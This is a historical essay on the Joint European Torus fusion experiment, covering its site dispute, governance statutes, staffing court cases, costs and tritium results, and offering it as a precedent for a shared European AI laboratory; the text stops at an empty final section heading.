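# The Joint European Torus (JET) as a precedent for a shared frontier AI facility

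## How JET was proposed and why its site took two years to agree, 1970–1977

The Joint European Torus (JET) was a nuclear fusion experiment at Culham, near Oxford in England. European states built and paid for it together, and it ran from 1983 to 2023. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would have governments pool money and computing power in one laboratory. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Partners in such projects must agree on where to put the facility, who pays and who is in charge, so people planning a shared AI facility have some reason to study JET. Its partners agreed quickly on the machine but then spent two years arguing over the site.

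### Fusion, the tokamak and Euratom

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as in the Sun. The easiest fuel to fuse on Earth is a mix of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium (D-T). Mlynář (2007), in *Focus On*, an introduction to JET that he wrote while working there, explains that the two nuclei fuse and then split into a helium nucleus and a neutron, which carries off most of the energy. This happens only above about 100 million degrees, when the fuel has become a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Touching a wall would cool and contaminate the plasma, so physicists use magnetic fields to hold it away from the walls. A tokamak does this in a ring-shaped vessel. Coils produce a magnetic field around the ring, a strong electric current in the plasma produces another, and the two combine into a spiral field that traps the particles.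 The usual measure of success is Q, the fusion power produced divided by the heating power put in, with break-even at Q = 1.

JET's host site had to handle radioactive material safely, because the tritium fuel is radioactive and the neutrons from fusion make the machine radioactive too. Driving the plasma current also required a very large electricity supply that could withstand sudden swings in demand.

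The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), created by a 1957 treaty, ran Europe's joint fusion programme, which was modest in the 1960s. The programme's former director, Palumbo, recalled in a talk reprinted by Mlynář that Brussels signed contracts with national laboratories, beginning with the French in 1959, and helped them exchange staff and avoid duplicate work. These became the "associated laboratories". In August 1968, Soviet physicists reported results from their T-3 tokamak that looked implausibly good. A team from Culham, a laboratory owned by the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), took its own laser equipment to Moscow to check them. The team measured temperatures of around 10 million degrees, according to UKAEA's short history *Mission to Moscow*. No earlier fusion machine had come close. Palumbo's office asked the member states for a larger five-year programme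 centred on tokamaks, noting the need for one very large joint machine, and received slightly more money than it had requested.

### From Pease's suggestion to a finished design

The fullest chronology of what followed is *The Joint European Torus* (Sheffield, 1983), a presentation to an American workshop on international collaboration by John Sheffield, a fusion scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It begins in June 1970, when Bas Pease, the director of Culham, suggested a 20-year plan that would include a European "ignition" experiment, in which fusion heats the plasma enough to keep the reaction going. Euratom's liaison group of laboratory scientists backed the idea in November. A working group formed in October 1971 and began work in February 1972, while physicists at Culham and at Fontenay-aux-Roses, near Paris, drew up designs. In spring 1973 the working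 group proposed a tokamak with a plasma current of 3 million amperes. It was to test how plasma behaves as machines grow, and to burn D-T fuel so that physicists could study how the helium nuclei heat the plasma.

Scientists were planning JET before the oil crisis of the early 1970s, although UKAEA's *Reaching for the stars*, an anniversary history of Culham, traces the project to that crisis. Pease made his suggestion three years before the crisis, and the design team started in September 1973, a month before the oil embargo. High oil prices probably did help ministers see the value of fusion.

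The design team worked at Culham, in Britain, under a young French engineer, Paul-Henri Rebut, and adopted the French design. This arrangement did not settle where JET would be built. Rebut aimed for a plasma volume about a hundred times that of existing machines. The team finished the conceptual design by May 1975.

The European Commission's *Communication of the Commission to the Council on the JET Project* (1976) put the cost of five years of construction at 135 million units of account, the Community's bookkeeping currency. In May 1975 JET's supervisory board had asked engineers from another branch of UKAEA, at Risley, to check the design and the cost independently. Their first estimate was 23 million units higher. After the two teams reviewed their differences, the gap shrank to 5 million, plus another 6.5 million if the builders took an extra year to test full prototypes before ordering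 parts in series. The project's reserve almost exactly covered both sums. In May 1976 the Consultative Committee for Fusion, which advised the Commission, unanimously urged ministers to build the machine. The United States, the Soviet Union and Japan were all working on large tokamaks of their own.

### Six candidates and a change of criteria

The site search had begun with a questionnaire in May 1974. In February 1975 a site committee reported on six places: Cadarache in France, Culham in Britain, Garching and Jülich in West Germany, Ispra in Italy, and Mol in Belgium. Grenoble had also been on the list at first. The committee rated each site on four criteria. The Committee of Permanent Representatives (COREPER), the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, later backed a further criterion, that the site should already have a major fusion laboratory. Sheffield gives the results as follows.

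| Site | Electrical power | Safe handling of tritium and radioactive material | Supporting facilities | Social aspects | Major fusion laboratory on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadarache | good | excellent | good | very good | no |
| Culham | very good | fair | good | fair | yes |
| Garching | good | fair | good | very good | yes |
| Ispra | excellent | very good | good | excellent | no |
| Jülich | very good | very good | very good | fair | yes |
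| Mol | fair | very good | fair | good | no |

Ispra equalled or beat both Culham and Garching on each of the four original criteria. It was also the seat of the Community's own Joint Research Centre, so choosing it would not have given JET to any single country's laboratory. The Commission proposed Ispra in January 1976. According to Sheffield, Britain, France and West Germany were all hostile to the proposal.

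The European Commission argued for Ispra again that June, basing its case on the site's electricity supply. Ispra was on a line between a thermal and a hydroelectric power station and could power JET directly from the grid, while other sites might need expensive flywheel generators to store energy between pulses. The British member of the fusion committee replied that Culham could now do without the flywheels too, but JET later had two of them.

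Britain argued for Culham because of the expertise of its staff. Alex Eadie, the junior energy minister, told the House of Commons in November 1976 that an experiment this difficult would run into trouble during construction and early operation, and that the team would then need plasma physicists and engineers close at hand (Hansard, 1976). Ispra had no relevant experience, while Culham had built and run many machines and had directed its programme towards tokamaks since 1970.

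That argument was serious but also convenient. COREPER adopted it during 1976, which disqualified Ispra, Cadarache and Mol and left Italy, France and Belgium without a candidate. Sheffield notes that some people replied at the time that other fusion work could move to wherever JET went, and that JET's own staff would form a strong team, as CERN's had. The criterion also did not favour Culham over its German rivals. Jülich matched or beat Culham on all four of the committee's ratings, yet by March 1977 Garching was the only German site still under consideration.

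The ratings mattered much less after October 1976, when ministers agreed that the host would bring its site up to a standard condition at its own expense. Britain later promised a European school for the children of foreign staff; Ispra had been well ahead on schooling. In retrospect, Sheffield thought it was a mistake to rank the sites at all, since "the best site is the site chosen" as long as it meets the minimum requirements.

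### The Council meetings, December 1975 to September 1977

The decision lay with the Council of Ministers, where research ministers, and sometimes foreign ministers, represented the nine member governments. Britain was already arguing for Culham when the research ministers first discussed the question on 15 December 1975. They agreed on JET's merits, as the energy secretary, Tony Benn, reported in Hansard (1976), but the Commission had not yet formally proposed a site. Sheffield describes Italy as intransigent over Ispra at that meeting. The Commission had made its proposal by the time ministers met on 24 February 1976, but they again took no position on the site. They approved the rest of the five-year fusion programme, at 124 million units, but released money for 1976 only.

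Foreign ministers tried to agree on a site on 29 June and 19 July. They favoured a rapid start but left the site to the research ministers, who did not discuss it when they met on 21 October. The research ministers did provisionally settle how to split the cost, with Euratom to pay 80 per cent, and agreed that the host country would take over the buildings, equipment and liabilities at the end of the project. They also agreed to create a joint undertaking, a separate legal body that the Euratom treaty allows for a single shared project. On 18 November they released the remaining funds for the rest of the fusion programme, again without JET.

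The Commission had meanwhile suggested a way to settle the site if ministers had not agreed on one by the end of 1976. The JET Council, the project's future governing board, would recommend a site by a two-thirds majority, and the Commission would make the choice on that basis. Eadie told the Commons that this was "entirely contrary to the accepted principles for decision taking in the Community". He argued that a question that had needed so much discussion among ministers should stay with them.

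Britain had a clear interest in that principle, because the Commission had just repeated its preference for Ispra, and a government that could hold out in the Council of Ministers might lose a vote on the JET Council. Arthur Palmer, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee, said in the same debate that leaving the matter to ministers kept it more in Britain's own hands. Sheffield drew the opposite lesson from these years and advised later projects to use "a carefully worked out majority system" without vetoes.

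A vote might well have saved most of a year. It is less clear whether the countries that lost would have stayed in the project, though some evidence suggests Britain would have. Walter Marshall, UKAEA's deputy chairman, had told Palmer's committee that Britain should go on supporting the joint project even if it was built elsewhere and Culham's own fusion budget shrank. Palmer agreed, because Britain could no longer afford fusion research of this size alone.

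### Why the site and the management structure blocked each other

In January 1977 Britain took over the chair of the Council for six months. The research ministers met on 29 March and made more progress than before, cutting the list of sites to Culham and Garching, but then disagreed over how JET should be organised. As Eadie explained a few days later in Hansard (1977), some governments held that nobody could choose the site until the organisation was settled, and some found the proposed organisation unacceptable. He said this had surprised everyone, because most had thought the organisation was already decided. Sheffield blamed Britain and France for the failure.

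The choice of site and the choice of legal form were already linked before that meeting. In its June 1976 paper the Commission had described two possible legal forms for JET. In one, all the partners would sign an agreement and Euratom would act for them in law. In the other, JET would be an independent legal body. The Commission preferred the first because it had chosen Ispra. It did not explain the connection, but the reasoning was probably that Ispra belonged to the Community, which could sign contracts and employ people there in its own name. At Culham or Garching, a national organisation would own the laboratory next door and supply many of the staff, so the other partners would want some legal separation between that organisation and JET. Staffing was the part of the structure still unsettled after October 1976. Ministers accepted that the host would second people to JET, but not that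 the remaining staff should be temporary employees of the Commission.

Bargaining, however, gave governments a reason to settle the terms of management before choosing the site. A country that had already won the site would have had little reason to compromise on them. But each government judged those terms by which country it expected to host JET.

The choice of site also affected national laboratories' plans for other machines. According to the Commission, if JET went to Jülich, the Germans would not build their TEXTOR tokamak there; if it went to Garching, a device planned for that site would be dropped; and if it went to Cadarache, a French machine might move there from Fontenay-aux-Roses. The Commission complained that people now suspected selfish motives behind every initiative.

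British tactics did not help. Gerald Kaufman, a junior industry minister, chaired the March meeting, and MPs cited press reports that he did so to let Benn argue for Culham. One Labour MP blamed the failure on smaller countries annoyed that Britain had refused the Community's farm price proposals, though Eadie said he had assurances that farming had nothing to do with it. In a Lords exchange in June (Hansard, 1977), the Earl of Lauderdale spoke of irritation in Belgium and the Netherlands at "rather crude tactics" and asked whether Britain was still blocking research funds for Ispra. Lord Strabolgi, the government's spokesman, did not deny it, but said it made no sense to settle the fusion programme piecemeal while JET, its intended centrepiece, was undecided.

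### The design team at risk

All this time Rebut's team was waiting at Culham on short contracts. The Commission had warned in June 1976 that repeated delays were discouraging the staff, that keeping the team at its existing size was becoming difficult, and that enlarging it was almost impossible. Each month without a site also delayed the machine by a month. The engineers could not finish the buildings or the power supplies until the site was chosen, and if they guessed, they might order equipment that the final site did not need.

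The contracts were due to run out on 30 June 1977. After the failure in March the Commission undertook to extend them, and Sheffield lists an agreement on a phase for winding the project down among the ministers' next steps. The heads of government discussed JET in London at the end of June but reached no agreement, and in July the foreign ministers put the matter off until 20 September. Europhysics News, the magazine of the European Physical Society, reported that summer that the team had funding for August and September and doubted that its members would put up with a "hand to mouth existence" for much longer. The magazine compared JET with CERN's large accelerator of the late 1960s, which had also started with a quarrel. CERN already had a single international site, and its members had managed to appoint a project leader, who then brought them to agreement, whereas JET had only the leader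 of a design team.

On 20 September the foreign ministers failed again.

### October 1977

COREPER worked out arrangements for management and staff, which the foreign ministers accepted on 17 October. This removed the obstacle that had stopped the March meeting and left only the choice between Culham and Garching.

At the same time, members of a Palestinian group were holding a hijacked Lufthansa airliner to press for the release of imprisoned members of the Red Army Faction, a West German militant group. Time's *Terror and Triumph at Mogadishu* describes how the British prime minister, James Callaghan, called the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, to offer support, which Schmidt gladly accepted. Britain supplied two experts, stun grenades, and sensitive listening devices to locate the hijackers inside the aircraft. On 18 October a West German police unit stormed the airliner at Mogadishu,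 in Somalia, and rescued the passengers.

One week later, on 25 October, the research ministers settled on Culham. Sheffield writes that they "agree" on the site, and Eadie told the Commons in January 1978 that the Council "has chosen" it (Hansard, 1978). Neither says whether there was a vote, and their wording would fit either a consensus or a majority decision.

People still tell a story about JET that arose because the two dates were so close. Edwards (2014), a fusion blogger who was working on the machine, writes that it is "often said" that West Germany and Britain unofficially agreed after the rescue that JET would go to Culham, but he gives no source. Sheffield lists the hijacking and the British help among the steps that led to JET, between the management agreement and the choice of site, but draws no conclusion from them.

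The story is worth taking seriously, partly because the timing fits. By October Culham's only rival was German, so Britain needed Schmidt's goodwill, which it lacked. Callaghan had also made JET a matter for the two leaders in person by announcing in June that he would raise it with the other heads of government.

Most of the movement towards Culham, however, came before the hijacking. The list of sites was down to two in March. In mid-June, Eadie reported considerable progress in narrowing the remaining differences (Hansard, 1977). A week later, on 21 June, four months before the rescue, the commissioner responsible, Guido Brunner, told journalists that the Commission now supported Culham and that he hoped Schmidt would agree. The settlement on management came during the hijacking, the day before the aircraft was stormed and probably after Callaghan had made his call. British help may have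 made it easier for Schmidt to give up Garching, or brought forward a concession that he was going to make anyway. The evidence does not establish that Britain supplied the grenades in exchange for the laboratory, since Edwards tells the story without citing a witness or a document.

By January 1978 an interim JET Council of officials and experts from ten countries was drafting the statutes. Tom King, an opposition MP, asked Eadie how many staff Culham had lost through the delay, but Eadie had no figures to give him.

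## Who paid, who decided and who employed the staff: the 1978 statutes in practice

Ministers turned the interim council's draft statutes into law with the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 30 May 1978*. It set up the JET Joint Undertaking for twelve years from 1 June, with its seat at Culham, and gave it a single management "entirely responsible for the execution of the project". The Undertaking was a legal person, so it could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its members were Euratom and, for most countries, the body that did the fusion research, such as the UKAEA or the French atomic energy commission. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg joined as states. Sweden, which was outside the Community, was a member from the start, and Switzerland joined in 1979. Sheffield reprinted the statutes as they stood that October.

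### The 80/10/10 split

Euratom paid 80 per cent of JET's expenditure and the UKAEA 10 per cent. The members that had a contract of association with Euratom shared the remaining 10 per cent. Each one's share depended on how much Euratom had contributed to its laboratory's programme the year before, so countries with large fusion programmes paid more. The European Commission (1979) applied this rule when the JET Council was considering an early upgrade of the machine. The upgrade would cost about 60 million units, of which Euratom would pay 48 million, the UKAEA 6 million and the associated laboratories 6 million between them.

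The UKAEA probably paid somewhat more than its 10 per cent. It also had a contract of association, and the article on financing did not exempt it from the last 10 per cent, which members with such contracts shared. A member without a contract owed no direct contribution but could still vote.

The host's premium dates from October 1976. The Commission had proposed that the associated laboratories share the whole 20 per cent that the Community did not pay. According to Eadie's account in Hansard, the smaller states in particular wanted the host to pay something extra, and all the ministers accepted a Danish proposal of 10 per cent. This halved what every other laboratory owed, since the laboratories now shared 10 million in each 100 million instead of 20 million. If the UKAEA's normal share among the laboratories was a fifth, its own bill as host rose from 4 million to 12 million. Because ministers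 agreed to this a year before they chose the site, those who still hoped to host JET did not know whether the premium would raise or lower their bill, which probably made it easier to settle than it would have been later.

The percentages understate what governments paid, because the member states also financed Euratom's 80 million through the Community's general budget. In illustrative round figures, a host country that supplied a fifth of that budget would have paid 16 million through it, on top of the UKAEA's 10 million. A country that supplied three-tenths would have paid 24 million without hosting the machine. The host therefore bore an extra burden, but it was smaller than the statutes alone would suggest.

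Preparing the site added to that burden. An annex to the statutes required the UKAEA to bring the site to a "standard condition" at its own cost. It had to provide free land with room for JET to expand, and roads that could carry the heaviest components. It also had to bring in power supplies of up to 500 megawatts, provide 25 megawatts of water cooling that could later double, and obtain every permit, including those for running with tritium. Temporary offices were free for the first two years. After that, JET paid rent for 6,000 square metres of permanent offices, laboratories and workshops, and bought services such as the fire brigade, the library and the canteen at "proven cost". The British government made a further concession in July 1978 with *The European Communities (Privileges of the Joint European Torus) Order 1978*, which exempted JET from customs duties and gave it the same relief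 from most other taxes as a foreign sovereign power.

The statutes confirmed that the host would take over the machine and JET's other assets when the project ended, at its own cost and liability. JET paid to dispose of its radioactive waste while the project lasted, and the host paid afterwards. Eadie presented this to the Commons as a fair exchange because the host would decide how to dismantle the equipment and would keep valuable buildings and power supplies. For six months after the project ended, the Commission could still ask to use any of the assets for Community fusion research, and the host had to provide them without charging rent or depreciation.

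### Votes on the JET Council

Each member, or pair of bodies from the same country, sent two representatives to the JET Council and cast one weighted vote. A decision needed at least 26 votes in favour, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. The weights were these once Switzerland had joined:

| Members | Votes each | Votes together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Euratom, France, Italy, UKAEA, West Germany | 5 | 25 |
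| Belgium, Denmark, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland | 2 | 10 |
| Ireland, Luxembourg | 1 | 2 |
| All members | | 37 |

A decision needed 26 votes. The five largest members had 25 between them, so they always needed at least one small member. No single member had a veto. If one large member opposed a proposal, 32 votes remained, and if two did, 27 remained, so the proposal could still pass if no more than one of those 27 votes was lost. Three large members could block any proposal, and so could the seven small members if they all voted together, because their 12 votes left only 25 on the other side.

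The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 June 1983 approving amendments to the Statutes* gave Greece one vote when it joined and left the voting threshold at 26. The voting rules were part of the settlement that had allowed the project to go ahead. The European Commission's *Proposal for the Accession of Switzerland to the Joint European Torus (JET)* (1979) noted that the weights and threshold followed the terms ministers had set on 17 October 1977.

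The partners ran JET by weighted majority. Euratom paid 80 per cent of JET's costs but held only 5 of the 37 votes, about 14 per cent. However, the Community's institutions limited what the partners could decide. The JET Council could not adopt its budget until the Community had adopted its own and the Commission had reported how much of that was for JET. The financial regulations needed the Commission's agreement. Any change to the statutes, including an extension of JET's life, had to go back to the Council of Ministers as a Commission proposal.

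### The director, the exit rules and the results

The JET Council had to meet at least twice a year. It approved the budget, the development plan and any significant change in the machine's design. An executive committee with the same voting weights met at least six times a year and approved contract awards. JET had to choose the most technically and economically efficient tender, while the director tried to spread the work as widely as possible. The statutes did not promise any country orders in proportion to its payments.

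The director was JET's chief executive and was responsible for safety. The first director was Hans-Otto Wüster, with Rebut as his deputy. Everyone on the project team came under the director's "sole management authority", whoever employed them. The director could propose senior staff, but the JET Council nominated them and either the Commission or the UKAEA formally appointed them.

No member could leave during the first five years. After that, a member could give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, but it still owed its share of every commitment made up to that date and had no claim on the assets. The other members then had six months to decide whether to continue. The host could never withdraw. This protected the partners, who were paying for a machine they could not move, from a change of government or policy in Britain. The British government could still create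 difficulties for JET, for instance over permits, and the members had only a three-person arbitration tribunal to settle disputes about the statutes.

Euratom owned all the information that the project generated. Members could use it free of charge for their own research. They also received free, irrevocable licences to any patents and could grant sublicences after consulting the Commission. In return, each member had to give JET any of its own information and inventions that the project needed, unless it had obligations to third parties. Governments and companies in the Community, Sweden and Switzerland received regular reports. The JET Council decided whether to release information to anyone else, although the statutes protected the "customary exchange of views and ideas between scientists". These terms were generous to members and suited a field in which commercial use was decades away.

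### One team, two employers

Staffing was the weakest part of the statutes. People the UKAEA assigned to JET remained its employees, on its pay and conditions, while the Commission employed people from the other members as temporary Community staff on better terms. Each member also promised to take back the people it had supplied when their work at JET ended, a guarantee known at JET as a "return ticket".

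The difference in pay affected most of the team. In 1986 the JET Council approved 260 posts for UKAEA staff, 165 for Euratom staff and 19 for staff from the Commission's own fusion programme, according to *Eagle and Others v Commission* (2004), a judgment of the Court of First Instance, the lower of the two Community courts. In the House of Lords, Lord Beswick said that the British earned half as much as the Europeans working beside them (Hansard, 1987). The government's spokesman, Viscount Davidson, neither confirmed nor denied the figure, but replied that UKAEA staff had known the terms when they were assigned to JET and had a right to return to the Authority. Lord Tordoff thought it was normal for multinational organisations to pay different nationalities differently.

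A group of British staff had asked JET's director to appoint them to the Commission's temporary posts. When he refused, they went to the Court of Justice, which ruled against them in *Ainsworth v Commission and Council* in January 1987. The judges accepted that the real purpose of the staffing rules was to treat people differently according to which member had supplied them. They held that this was lawful only if there was an objective justification, and found one because JET was a research project with a limited life and the UKAEA, as host, had responsibilities that no other member had.

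A petition to the European Parliament gathered 206 signatures in 1990, and the following year the Parliament warned that the pay gap would cause tension at JET. By June 1992 MPs were asking about a threatened strike, and the government answered that pay was a matter for the UKAEA's management and staff (Hansard, 1992). This was true of the UKAEA's own pay scales, but the UKAEA and its unions could not change the statutes that kept UKAEA staff out of Commission posts.

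In December 1996 the Court of First Instance reached the opposite conclusion in *Altmann and Others v Commission*. The judges found that everyone on the project team had come through the same competitions, worked for the same director and earned promotion on merit alone. The main change since 1987 was in the justification for treating them differently. Ministers had repeatedly extended JET's life, and the UKAEA played a smaller part in running it and no longer objected to staff leaving for the Commission. The industrial dispute had also disrupted the work, and the recruitment system was not working as intended. The court therefore held the rules unlawful, but awarded no damages because it did not consider the breach serious enough.

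A second judgment on the same day concerned Peter Stott, a physicist who had tried to get round the rules. He had worked at JET since 1979 and had run one of its experimental divisions since 1981. JET's director had told him that he could qualify for a Euratom post if another member guaranteed him a job afterwards, and in 1993 he obtained an offer from Sweden. The director replied that this was not a real guarantee. When Stott produced a firmer one, the director cited budget difficulties and the approaching end of the project. In *Peter Esmond Stott v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), the Court of First Instance held that British staff must be as free as anyone else to change their sponsoring organisation. It annulled the refusal but considered a claim for compensation premature.

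Ministers amended the statutes in October 1998. From then on every member, including the UKAEA, would lend staff who stayed on their home employer's terms and received an allowance. For new appointments, this removed the distinction between the host's staff and other members' staff, but the joint undertaking had only fourteen months left.

### The contractors' claims

The large payments went to people who had never been on the official project team. From its early years JET had trouble filling its posts. In 1989 its budget allowed for 470 team members, but it had only 383. It made up the difference with workers from outside agencies, on one-year contracts that JET could end at a month's notice. These workers held 37 per cent of the filled posts in 1986 and about half in 1998.

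Richard Eagle and twelve others, among them draughtsmen, engineers and physicists, claimed the pay they would have received as temporary Community staff. Eight of them had worked at JET for more than ten years. The Commission argued that they were employees of other companies and had never applied to join the team. It also argued that they had overstated their tasks and that most of these had no direct equivalent in the team. At the hearing, however, it admitted that their qualifications and experience were similar to those of team members. JET's own staff list for 1997 showed agency workers in charge of four groups, including the one responsible for the magnets.

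The Court of First Instance ruled for the contractors in October 2004. The original statutes had a category of "other personnel", whom the Commission was supposed to recruit to temporary posts, but the Commission had never used it. The judges concluded that hiring essential staff through agencies was a misuse of procedure and that the Commission had committed "serious misconduct". The contractors won damages because the Commission had broken the statutes in its treatment of them, while the UKAEA staff in the 1996 case had won none because the statutes themselves had caused their disadvantage. The judges limited the contractors' compensation to roughly the last five years before each claim, and refused any for lost job prospects after JET ended in 1999.

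A parallel case, *Sanders And Others v Commission (Staff Regulations)*, covered another 95 workers. In July 2007 the court set the damages in the two cases at almost £30 million, according to *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007), an announcement by the claimants' barristers at Monckton Chambers. If all 108 people shared it, the average was about £275,000 each. A tribunal dismissed the claims of a further 110 workers as out of time, and in *Allen and Others v Commission (Appeal)* in 2011 the appeal judges rejected their argument that there was no time limit.

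The Commission had to pay because it had failed to offer the contractors temporary posts. The cost therefore fell on the Community budget, and the UKAEA and the other laboratories did not have to contribute their 10 per cent shares. JET's members had benefited from cheaper staff for two decades, but most of them were not directly liable when the courts found the arrangement unlawful.

### Sheffield's lessons

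Sheffield drew up his list of JET's good and bad features in December 1983, six months after the machine had started up on schedule. He most praised the project's authority over technical decisions and its own management. He also liked the communication within the team, the return tickets and mobility allowances that attracted good people, and the phased contracts that let industry begin work before ministers had approved construction. His main lesson was that a strong and representative board should delegate all aspects of the work to the project.

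The punctual start supports his view on delegation. So does a 2007 Council decision on fusion research, which credited JET with meeting or exceeding all its design objectives and demonstrating the value of a joint undertaking. But the Council was praising its own creation, and neither the start date nor the results show how much was due to good management and how much to Rebut's design, which the team had completed three years before the statutes existed.

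Sheffield complained that the project did not control the development of its plasma heating systems and diagnostics, the instruments that measure the plasma. This lack of control came from the statutes, under which the associated laboratories did some of JET's work through their own contracts with Euratom, and those contracts covered the cost. The director had full authority over the people at Culham but had to work by arrangement with a laboratory in France or Germany. Sheffield gave no figure for any resulting delay or extra cost, so it is hard to say how much this mattered.

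He also blamed a "multiple galaxy clogging effect", meaning the number of bodies involved, from treasuries and two sets of ministers to the European Parliament and the scientific advisory groups. He proposed giving politicians a clear recommendation when a decision had to go to them. The history of the site does not support this very well, since the Commission repeatedly recommended Ispra without resolving the dispute. A recommendation that the large countries had already accepted might have worked better, but getting their agreement was the main difficulty.

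His advice to avoid unanimity and vetoes is better supported. The JET Council followed it, and no single member could block the project's budget or plans. But the rule did not apply to the choice of site, which had caused the trouble. Under the Euratom treaty, ministers could settle a joint undertaking's location and statutes by qualified majority, a weighted vote of the member states, but had to be unanimous about putting Community money into it. A government that had lost a vote on the site could therefore have blocked the Community's 80 per cent contribution. Majority voting would have helped only if all the governments had committed the money first.

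Sheffield was partly wrong about staffing. He counted the return ticket as a success, yet JET could not fill its team posts, and by the time of Stott's case the ticket had become an obstacle for British staff who wanted equal terms. He did not list the two sets of pay and conditions among the bad features, although the first of the *Ainsworth* cases reached the Court of Justice in the year he spoke. His more general advice, that partners should begin with an agreed plan for management and employment, was better. JET's partners had left the question of employment until the last weeks of a two-year argument, and they accepted a compromise that was tolerable for a twelve-year project but not for the twenty-one years that JET lasted.

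## What JET achieved, how its control changed and why it closed, 1983–2023

JET produced its first plasma on 25 June 1983, five years after the joint undertaking began work. The partners had planned on five years of construction, so the machine was on time, although in 1980 its managers had still hoped to start it early in 1983.

### What construction cost

Most of the increase in JET's estimated cost during construction was due to inflation. The European Commission's *Communication of the Commission to the European Parliament and to the Council* (1980) gives the original estimate as 184.6 million units of account at January 1977 prices. The same plan came to 253 million at January 1981 prices, because JET's costs had risen by 15.2 per cent in 1979 alone and the JET Council assumed the same rise for 1980. Errors and omissions in the estimate had also used up 12.8 million of a 17.2 million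 reserve, which the JET Council topped up by 6.8 million. This brought the total to 191.4 million at 1977 prices, less than 4 per cent above the original estimate, or 263.1 million at 1981 prices, 43 per cent above it.

The final construction cost was 198.8 million units of account. This figure must also be in 1977 prices, because the estimate in current money was already much higher in 1980. On that basis, the real overrun was 14.2 million, or just under 8 per cent. The 135 million figure ministers were given in 1976 is a poor baseline because it used an older unit of account and earlier prices.

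The overrun would have been larger if the construction budget had covered everything JET needed. The budget allowed 4.7 million for diagnostics, but in 1980 the director asked for 19 million. The planners had relied on experience with much smaller machines and had left out the cost of detailed design. The JET Council sent the request back, partly because it expected the associated laboratories to pay part of the cost. The budget also left out the upgrades needed to bring JET to full performance, which the director had estimated at 82.3 million at 1981 prices.

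### The tritium experiments

Most JET experiments used deuterium alone, which behaves much like D-T fuel but produces far fewer neutrons. The team used large amounts of tritium only in a few short campaigns. These were the best pulses:

| Pulse | Fusion power | Fusion energy | Duration | Q |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| November 1991 | 1.7 MW at peak | 2 MJ | about 2 s | 0.1–0.15 |
| 1997, power record | 16 MW at peak | 14 MJ | under 1 s near the peak | 0.67 |
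| 1997, energy record | about 4 MW on average | 21.7 MJ | about 5 s | about 0.2 |
| December 2021 | about 12 MW on average | 59 MJ | 5 s | 0.33 |
| October 2023 | about 12–14 MW on average | 69 MJ | 5–6 s | about 0.3–0.4 |

JET's 1991 experiment was the first in any tokamak to use a substantial amount of tritium, though the team kept it to about a tenth of the fuel to limit how radioactive the machine became. In 1997 JET used mixtures much richer in tritium. That year's most powerful pulse produced 16 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 24 MW of heating, a ratio (Q) of 0.67. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Milestones* gives a slightly lower figure of 0.65. The Q for 2023 is an estimate that assumes heating at or near JET's maximum of 38 MW.

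The 1997 record was for power, the rate at which the plasma releases energy, while the later records were for the total energy released over a whole pulse. The 16 MW pulse released 14 megajoules (MJ), as much as a plasma would produce in 0.9 seconds at that power, because the physicists could not sustain the peak. In a separate pulse that year, they ran the plasma at about a quarter of that power for about five seconds and got more energy.

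In 2021 JET produced 59 MJ of fusion energy in 5 seconds, an average of 11.8 MW. This was below the 1997 peak power but nearly three times the average in the longer 1997 pulse. Q was half the 1997 record, but the result was more useful for designing a power station because a power station has to run steadily.

JET never reached Q = 1, although its builders had hoped it would. The figure of about 1.3 sometimes quoted for the 1997 record comes from a computer calculation for the centre of the plasma only. Q leaves out the electricity for the magnets and other equipment, which brought JET's total demand to around 500 MW during a pulse. The record 69 MJ of fusion energy JET produced is equal to about 19 kilowatt-hours.

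### What the upgrades gave ITER

JET's later work was largely preparation for ITER, a much larger tokamak that Europe and six other partners are building beside Cadarache in France. One problem was removing helium and impurities, which cool the plasma and dilute the fuel. Between 1991 and 1993, engineers installed a divertor at the bottom of JET's vessel. Magnetic fields steer the outer layer of plasma into the divertor, where pumps remove the waste. ITER's design also includes one. The *Council Decision of 19 December 1991 approving amendments to the Statutes* gave JET more time for this work, because ministers wanted reliable ways to control impurities before anyone built the next machine.

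After the 1997 campaign, the inside of JET was too radioactive for people to work in freely. In 1998, operators used remote-controlled arms to replace components there for the first time. ITER will need the same technique on a larger scale, and the team now dismantling JET depends on it.

The largest change came between 2009 and 2011, when engineers replaced the carbon tiles inside JET with beryllium and tungsten, the materials then planned for ITER. Carbon withstands heat well but traps tritium, and ITER must limit how much tritium builds up inside it. JET's plasmas performed worse at first with the metal wall, but the 2021 and 2023 records showed ITER's designers that a plasma could sustain high power inside such a wall. The ITER project has since decided to use tungsten in place of the beryllium as well, so JET's wall was a less exact test of ITER's than JET's designers intended.

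### Comparison with TFTR and JT-60

The United States and Japan each built a machine of the same generation on their own. The American Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), at Princeton, produced its first plasma in December 1982, six months before JET. Japan's JT-60 followed in April 1985, nearly two years after JET. The European partners therefore built their machine about as fast as single countries did. They were delayed earlier, during the 22 months between the ministers' first discussion of JET and the choice of Culham. Without the dispute over the site, JET might well have started before TFTR, although it would have gained less than 22 months because some of the design work continued during the dispute.

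JET also did better with D-T fuel. TFTR first used it in quantity in December 1993, two years after JET, and reached 10.7 MW in 1994 with a Q of about 0.26. JT-60 never used tritium. Its best result, in 1998, was an "equivalent" Q of 1.25, which physicists calculated its deuterium plasma would have reached with D-T. That figure is not comparable with power that JET actually produced.

JET's lead over TFTR is hard to attribute to pooling. JET was larger and had a D-shaped plasma, which Rebut's team chose partly because it reduced the forces on the magnets. A national team with enough money could have made the same choice. Pooling did provide the money, at a time when British MPs doubted that their country could afford fusion research of this size alone.

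Pooled funding may also have helped JET last. TFTR closed in 1997, after Congress cut the American fusion budget, and JT-60 closed in 2008, while JET ran until 2023. Because several governments paid for JET through a common budget, a cut by one of them was less of a threat to it, at least while the host remained part of the arrangement.

### From joint undertaking to operating contract

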